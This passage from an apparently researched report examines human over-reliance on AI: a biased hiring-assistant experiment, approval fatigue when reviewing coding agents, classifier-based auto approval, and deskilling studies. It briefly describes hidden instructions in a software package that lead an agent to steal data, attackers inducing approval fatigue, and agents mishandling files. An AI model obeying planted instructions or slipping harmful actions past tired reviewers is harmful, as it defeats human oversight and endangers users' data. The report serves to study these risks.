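| Perfect | 0 of 10 | 0 of 190 | 0% | 0% |
| In the example | 6 of 10 | 6 of 190 | 60% | 3% |
| Worst possible | 10 of 10 | 10 of 190 | 100% | 5% |

All three reviewers agree with the agent 95% of the time. An approval rate mostly reflects how often the agent is right, so it rises when the agent improves, even if the reviewer has stopped reading. Measuring over-reliance alone isn't enough either, because a reviewer who rejects everything gets the best possible score, 0%.

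Over-reliance is hard to measure in ordinary work because harmful actions are rare. If a reviewer sees only 10 harmful actions and approves 6, their true rate of approving such actions could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Researchers therefore plant errors or control the recommendations people receive.

### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

The hiring audits described earlier tested models on their own, but a person usually makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether that person corrects a biased recommendation. Their analysis covers 1,526 screening scenarios and 528 people recruited online in the United States.

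In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which disguised the purpose of the study and showed who was paying attention. Half of the 16 jobs paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year and half paid $30,000 to $35,000.

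The team simulated the AI to control its bias exactly. Participants first chose without recommendations. They then saw recommendations from a neutral, a moderately biased and a severely biased assistant, in random order. The neutral assistant recommended one candidate from each group. The moderately biased one copied the racial preferences of three real embedding models, or reversed them. The severely biased one recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

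Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often participants chose two white candidates.

| Recommendations | AI, high-paid jobs | People, high-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
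| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Under severe bias, they followed the AI slightly less often, but still about 85% to 91% of the time.

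A low opinion of the AI gave people only limited protection from its bias. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor chose a white majority about 45 percentage points less often than they had without it. People who said the recommendations were unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias more easily.

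One possible remedy was an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The University of Washington, where most of the team works, announced that bias fell by 13% among people who took the test first. The evidence for this is weak. The test seemed to make choices less stereotyped, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The team also reported no significant effect on how closely people followed the AI.

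### What a simulated recruiter can show

The participants had little reason to resist the AI's recommendations. They had to choose three of four equally good candidates, so when the AI had recommended two, the obvious person to leave out was one of the other two. No single choice was wrong, so the experiment does not measure over-reliance in the strict sense. The harm comes from repeatedly leaving out people from the same group. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so we don't know whether participants would have followed a clearly wrong recommendation.

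Ties matter in real hiring, though, because a human reviewer would have to correct discrimination between equally qualified people. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings, the team argues that rules requiring a human in the loop aren't enough. The experiment supports the narrower claim that adding a reviewer doesn't by itself remove a racial preference.

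The effect may differ in size among professionals. Participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes and never had to work with anyone they chose. The team excluded 345 of 2,300 scenarios in which participants picked the unqualified candidate. The scenario without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between it and later scenarios. Working recruiters can also choose whether to look at recommendations, as users of the recruiting service studied in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) do for each job. The online participants did not have that option.

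### From one recommendation to hundreds of actions

The participants had all the evidence on one screen. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user of an agent is in a much worse position. The user wants the task finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe. The agent's plans, tool calls and results arrive faster than anyone can read them. A tool result may be misleading, and checking it can mean repeating the work the user delegated. Because most steps are fine, approval becomes a habit, and people do not easily switch from habit to careful analysis in the middle of a task.

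At 20 seconds each, 300 approvals take 100 minutes, which may be more time than the agent saved.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train the next model, approvals from tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The researchers ran no experiments and give no evidence that this has happened. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as people did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan is under way. That difference is real, but how well people adapt needs to be measured.

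A small experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, suggests that people are more likely to miss a coding agent's errors when automatic checks miss them too. In the experiment, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes its code was correct, sometimes it contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and sometimes it contained a defect that made the checks fail. Participants readily caught the defects that made the checks fail, but often missed the others while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

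The Thinkingbox tests showed that real agents often fail silently, so a user who waits for an error message would miss many of their failures.

The approval prompt may also be useless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

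### How users supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest body of field data. It analysed millions of interactions, many with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

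Anthropic concluded that experienced users aren't necessarily neglecting supervision, because they let the agent work until something goes wrong and then step in. The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that these users "don't intervene much more often".

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they turn approval off, they can only stop the agent by interrupting, so total interventions could fall even as interruptions rise. Turns may also last longer without approval prompts, which leaves more time for an interruption. An interruption also doesn't prove that the user caught an error, since people interrupt to add a detail or because they changed their minds.

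Some of Anthropic's other figures fit its interpretation better. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These users may have had less to correct.

People supervised agents less on complex tasks. When developers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and rated 0.8% as irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample of nearly a million.

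Field data like these can't show whether watching an agent is safer than approving its steps, because nobody knows how many harmful actions each kind of user let through.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic later measured over-reliance directly for step-by-step approval and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, which gives an over-reliance rate of 86%.

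Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier caught 89.0% of the commands. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have raised that to 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing. They might have been more alert if the classifier had handled the routine prompts.

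The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. But fatigue can't explain all the approvals, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often. The experiment's results do not include how often the classifier blocked safe actions, which is its equivalent of under-reliance. At one customer, Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, but Anthropic does not say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

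Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

This is good evidence that replacing step-by-step approval with a capable automatic check reduces safety very little, but poor evidence for dropping approval without a replacement. Many people had already done the latter. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

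### Fewer confirmations, better chosen

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a tired reviewer for approval more often can make an agent less safe. It compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. After three hundred harmless requests, the second system's reviewer is likely to click "approve" on a malicious one.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of when asking less is better. Suppose a reviewer who sees every action catches 5% of the harmful ones, and one who sees only a few selected actions catches 17%. If the selection includes a share s of all harmful actions, the second reviewer catches 0.17s of them. Asking less is then safer whenever

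0.17 × s > 0.05, or s > 29%

A filter that sends 70% of harmful actions to the reviewer would raise the share caught from 5% to about 12%. That is still very poor, so the remaining questions also need to be easier to judge.

Reviewing a whole plan may be easier than reviewing single commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that people read the plans, although a rejection isn't necessarily a caught error, because a user may just prefer another approach. Plan review is also a limited safeguard because the agent may later depart from the plan.

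Some platforms let people do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control back to a person, who can change the details of an action or add information before it runs. The same document warns that attackers may deliberately cause approval fatigue, or write harmless-looking summaries for people to approve.

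Automatic reviewers are taking over much of this work. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Cursor says that about 7% of chats in a similar mode of its coding tool are interrupted at least once. These figures measure convenience, and fewer interruptions are an improvement only if the software still stops harmful actions.

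Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, accepted that auto mode is better than constant confirmation but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed. He wanted independent tests, especially against hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. For example, a software package could include instructions to fetch some files with a second package before running its tests, and that second package could steal data. Each command would look like ordinary setup. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, a protection that does not depend on a person or a classifier recognising the attack. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

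### Explanations, stated doubt and enforced thinking

Studies disagree on whether explanations help people notice a bad recommendation, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), found that explanations helped in maze puzzles when they made the answer much easier to check. If the same is true of agents, a list of the files a command will delete should help more than a paragraph justifying the command.

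Stating uncertainty has had clearer benefits. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people take unhedged statements as confident, and that models make many of them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When it expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, although they still accepted some of its errors. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect.

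This remedy depends on the model expressing more uncertainty about wrong answers than right ones. If it hedges equally on both, users will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so under-reliance will rise as over-reliance falls. The GAIA results described earlier suggest that an agent's expressed uncertainty may not yet reliably indicate which steps need checking.

Designers can also make people think before they see or accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company guided by customer satisfaction would probably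 remove them.

These experiments tested single answers, not long agent sessions, where delays quickly become impractical. A 30-second pause before each of 100 approvals adds 50 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reserving such friction for consequential steps and letting software check anything that doesn't need human judgement.

They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether reviewers are still reading it, much as Anthropic's vendor did with the dangerous command. If a company planted 50 errors and its reviewers approved 40, it would estimate over-reliance at about 80%, with a range of roughly 66% to 90%. It could then respond with breaks, rotation or retraining. But planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to spot the planted errors without getting better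 at catching real ones.

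## What happens to people's skills when AI does the work

A reviewer can catch an agent's mistake only if they know enough to recognise it. People who hand their work to an AI may never acquire that knowledge, or may lose it. They may also misjudge how much the AI helps. These three problems need different remedies, though discussions of deskilling often treat them as one. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, points out that someone who has lost a skill can start practising it again. Someone who never learned it has no earlier ability to restore, and people who overestimate a tool see little reason to worry about either problem.

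### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that saw their code and would supply the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

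The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to the summary *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. They all completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

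The groups differed most on debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Debugging is also the skill that someone checking an agent's code needs most.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
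| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people who had no AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. This suggests that using AI doesn't have to prevent learning, but the groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with.

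The instructions also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which discourages learning, and the quiz came straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because the user doesn't have to think about what to ask, but they did not test this.

### A mathematics tutor that gives hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two designs of the same assistant. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised without AI. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not answers. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on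 Tests* gives the results relative to students without AI:

| Assistant | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

The researchers attribute the result to students using GPT Base as a "crutch" to get through the practice without doing the thinking. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that GPT Tutor differed only in its prompts and safeguards, so any company could build something similar without training a new model.

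GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but its students did no better on the test than those without AI, even though they had solved more than twice as many practice problems. Success during practice is therefore a poor measure of what a student has learned. AI can improve learning when the person still does the work. In a trial described in the same review, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

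### Did doctors lose a skill they already had?

The most discussed evidence of a lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The AI was an image detector that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, not a generative model. Four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the detector was introduced and the three months after.

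Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

The study was observational, so a change in patients might explain why doctors found adenomas less often without the detector. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and they examined nearly twice as many patients in the second period. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, but other differences between the patients may matter. Even with the detector on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a smaller share than they had found unaided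 in the first. Either the detector made up for only part of a lost skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further criticisms of the study by Budzyń and colleagues. The team had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and detection of advanced adenomas did not fall. Budzyń and colleagues also acknowledged that detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if those initial rates had been high partly by luck.

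A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with an AI detector. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
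|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp, which excludes a fall as large as the 31% in Poland. The less experienced doctors kept learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

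The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the detector is gone. If so, the Polish doctors probably became less attentive while they had the detector, rather than losing the ability to recognise adenomas.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a three-year study at one Japanese centre found no decline either, though the study team included the detector's developers. But a letter on the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the detector, and suggests that it may draw their attention to trivial growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

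Skills fade when people stop using them. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which the loss grew to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice, and mental skills faded faster than physical ones. Doctors who use an AI detector during colonoscopy still examine the bowel themselves, so these figures probably overstate their loss of skill. The figures are a better guide to jobs in which an agent takes over the whole task.

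### Ten minutes with GPT-5

Generative tools may also affect how well people use skills they already have. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions. They lost access without warning before the last three questions, which everyone answered unaided.

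| Experiment | Correct, never had AI | Correct, after losing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 74% | 57% |
| Fractions, second | 77% | 71% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% |

The gap in the first experiment is too large because the team excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and weak participants with GPT-5 could reach that threshold by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to six points.

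People who had lost access to AI also skipped more questions, which Liu and colleagues interpret as reduced persistence. The difference was clear in the first and third experiments, but in the second the rates were 10% and 7%, which could be chance. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying once the easy option was gone. Giving up for that reason is an effect of AI on effort, but it doesn't show that people had lost the ability to multiply fractions.

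As in the programming study, how people used AI seemed to matter. Participants in the second experiment who mostly asked for answers later got 65% right, while those who asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose these approaches themselves, although the groups had scored similarly at the start. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of work, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts an hour or builds up over years. They cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses in performance among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework, but it measured how well students retained knowledge, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

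Evidence from workplaces is mostly self-reported. In the interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared they could no longer do parts of their job without generative AI. Others had used it to learn about the technologies in the vacancies they were filling.

### Programmers who were slower and felt faster

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

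The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but feel like 1 hour 36 minutes.

In February, METR (2026) reported that a follow-up begun in August 2025 no longer found the slowdown. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR called its data "very weak evidence" of the size of the improvement and began redesigning the study.

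Later estimates are much higher but rely on weaker methods. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming a line of code was worth as much as before, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagreed.

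Programmers very probably work faster with current agents. How much faster is uncertain, because surveys rely on programmers' own estimates, and such estimates were wrong by about 39 percentage points in 2025. A programmer's own speed also doesn't account for extra work created for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster.

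### When losing a skill is harmless

Many people are worse at mental arithmetic than they would be without calculators, and few of them suffer for it. In a published reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about doctors, describing the change as "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

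The comparison with calculators is weaker for agents, because a calculator is almost never wrong and agents often are. When a person is the check on the system, the errors that get through are

share of work with an undetected error = model's error rate × (1 − share of errors the person catches)

If the model gets 10% of tasks wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 2% of the work contains an undetected error. If a better model gets only 6% wrong but the reviewer, now out of practice, catches only 60% of the errors, the undetected share rises to 2.4%. If the model improves to 1% wrong, fewer errors remain than at the start even if the reviewer catches none. The reviewer's skill may then no longer be needed for routine work, but someone must still be able to check that the error rate is 1%.

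Mitchell and colleagues connect this problem to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Automatic checks can replace some of that skill, as they did for dangerous commands in Claude Code, but only for errors they can detect.

A lost skill also matters when the system is unavailable. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a natural test of this, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Among 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, experienced programmers became slightly slower at routine tasks, while less experienced ones became faster and wrote better code. These results are reassuring, but ChatGPT was only a few months old, so nobody had had time to lose much skill. An outage today would affect people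 who now rely on AI, such as the developer who told METR that working without it felt like crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

The calculator argument has another weakness for children because, as Liu and colleagues point out, fractions are a prerequisite for algebra. A student who never masters fractions may be unable to learn things that a calculator doesn't do.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. If the AI improves detection, doctors practising without it are likely to miss more in real patients, which is a reason to use simulations where possible. An employer doesn't need to preserve every skill. A company that relies on programmers to check an agent's code has more reason to protect their debugging skills than their memory for syntax.

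### Emotional dependence

People can also come to depend on a chatbot for company, which is a different problem from losing a skill. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more reported greater loneliness and emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. A later analysis of real conversations with Claude by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found cases where users' beliefs, values or actions drifted from reality. Users rated those conversations favourably, so a company that relies on satisfaction scores could miss the harm.
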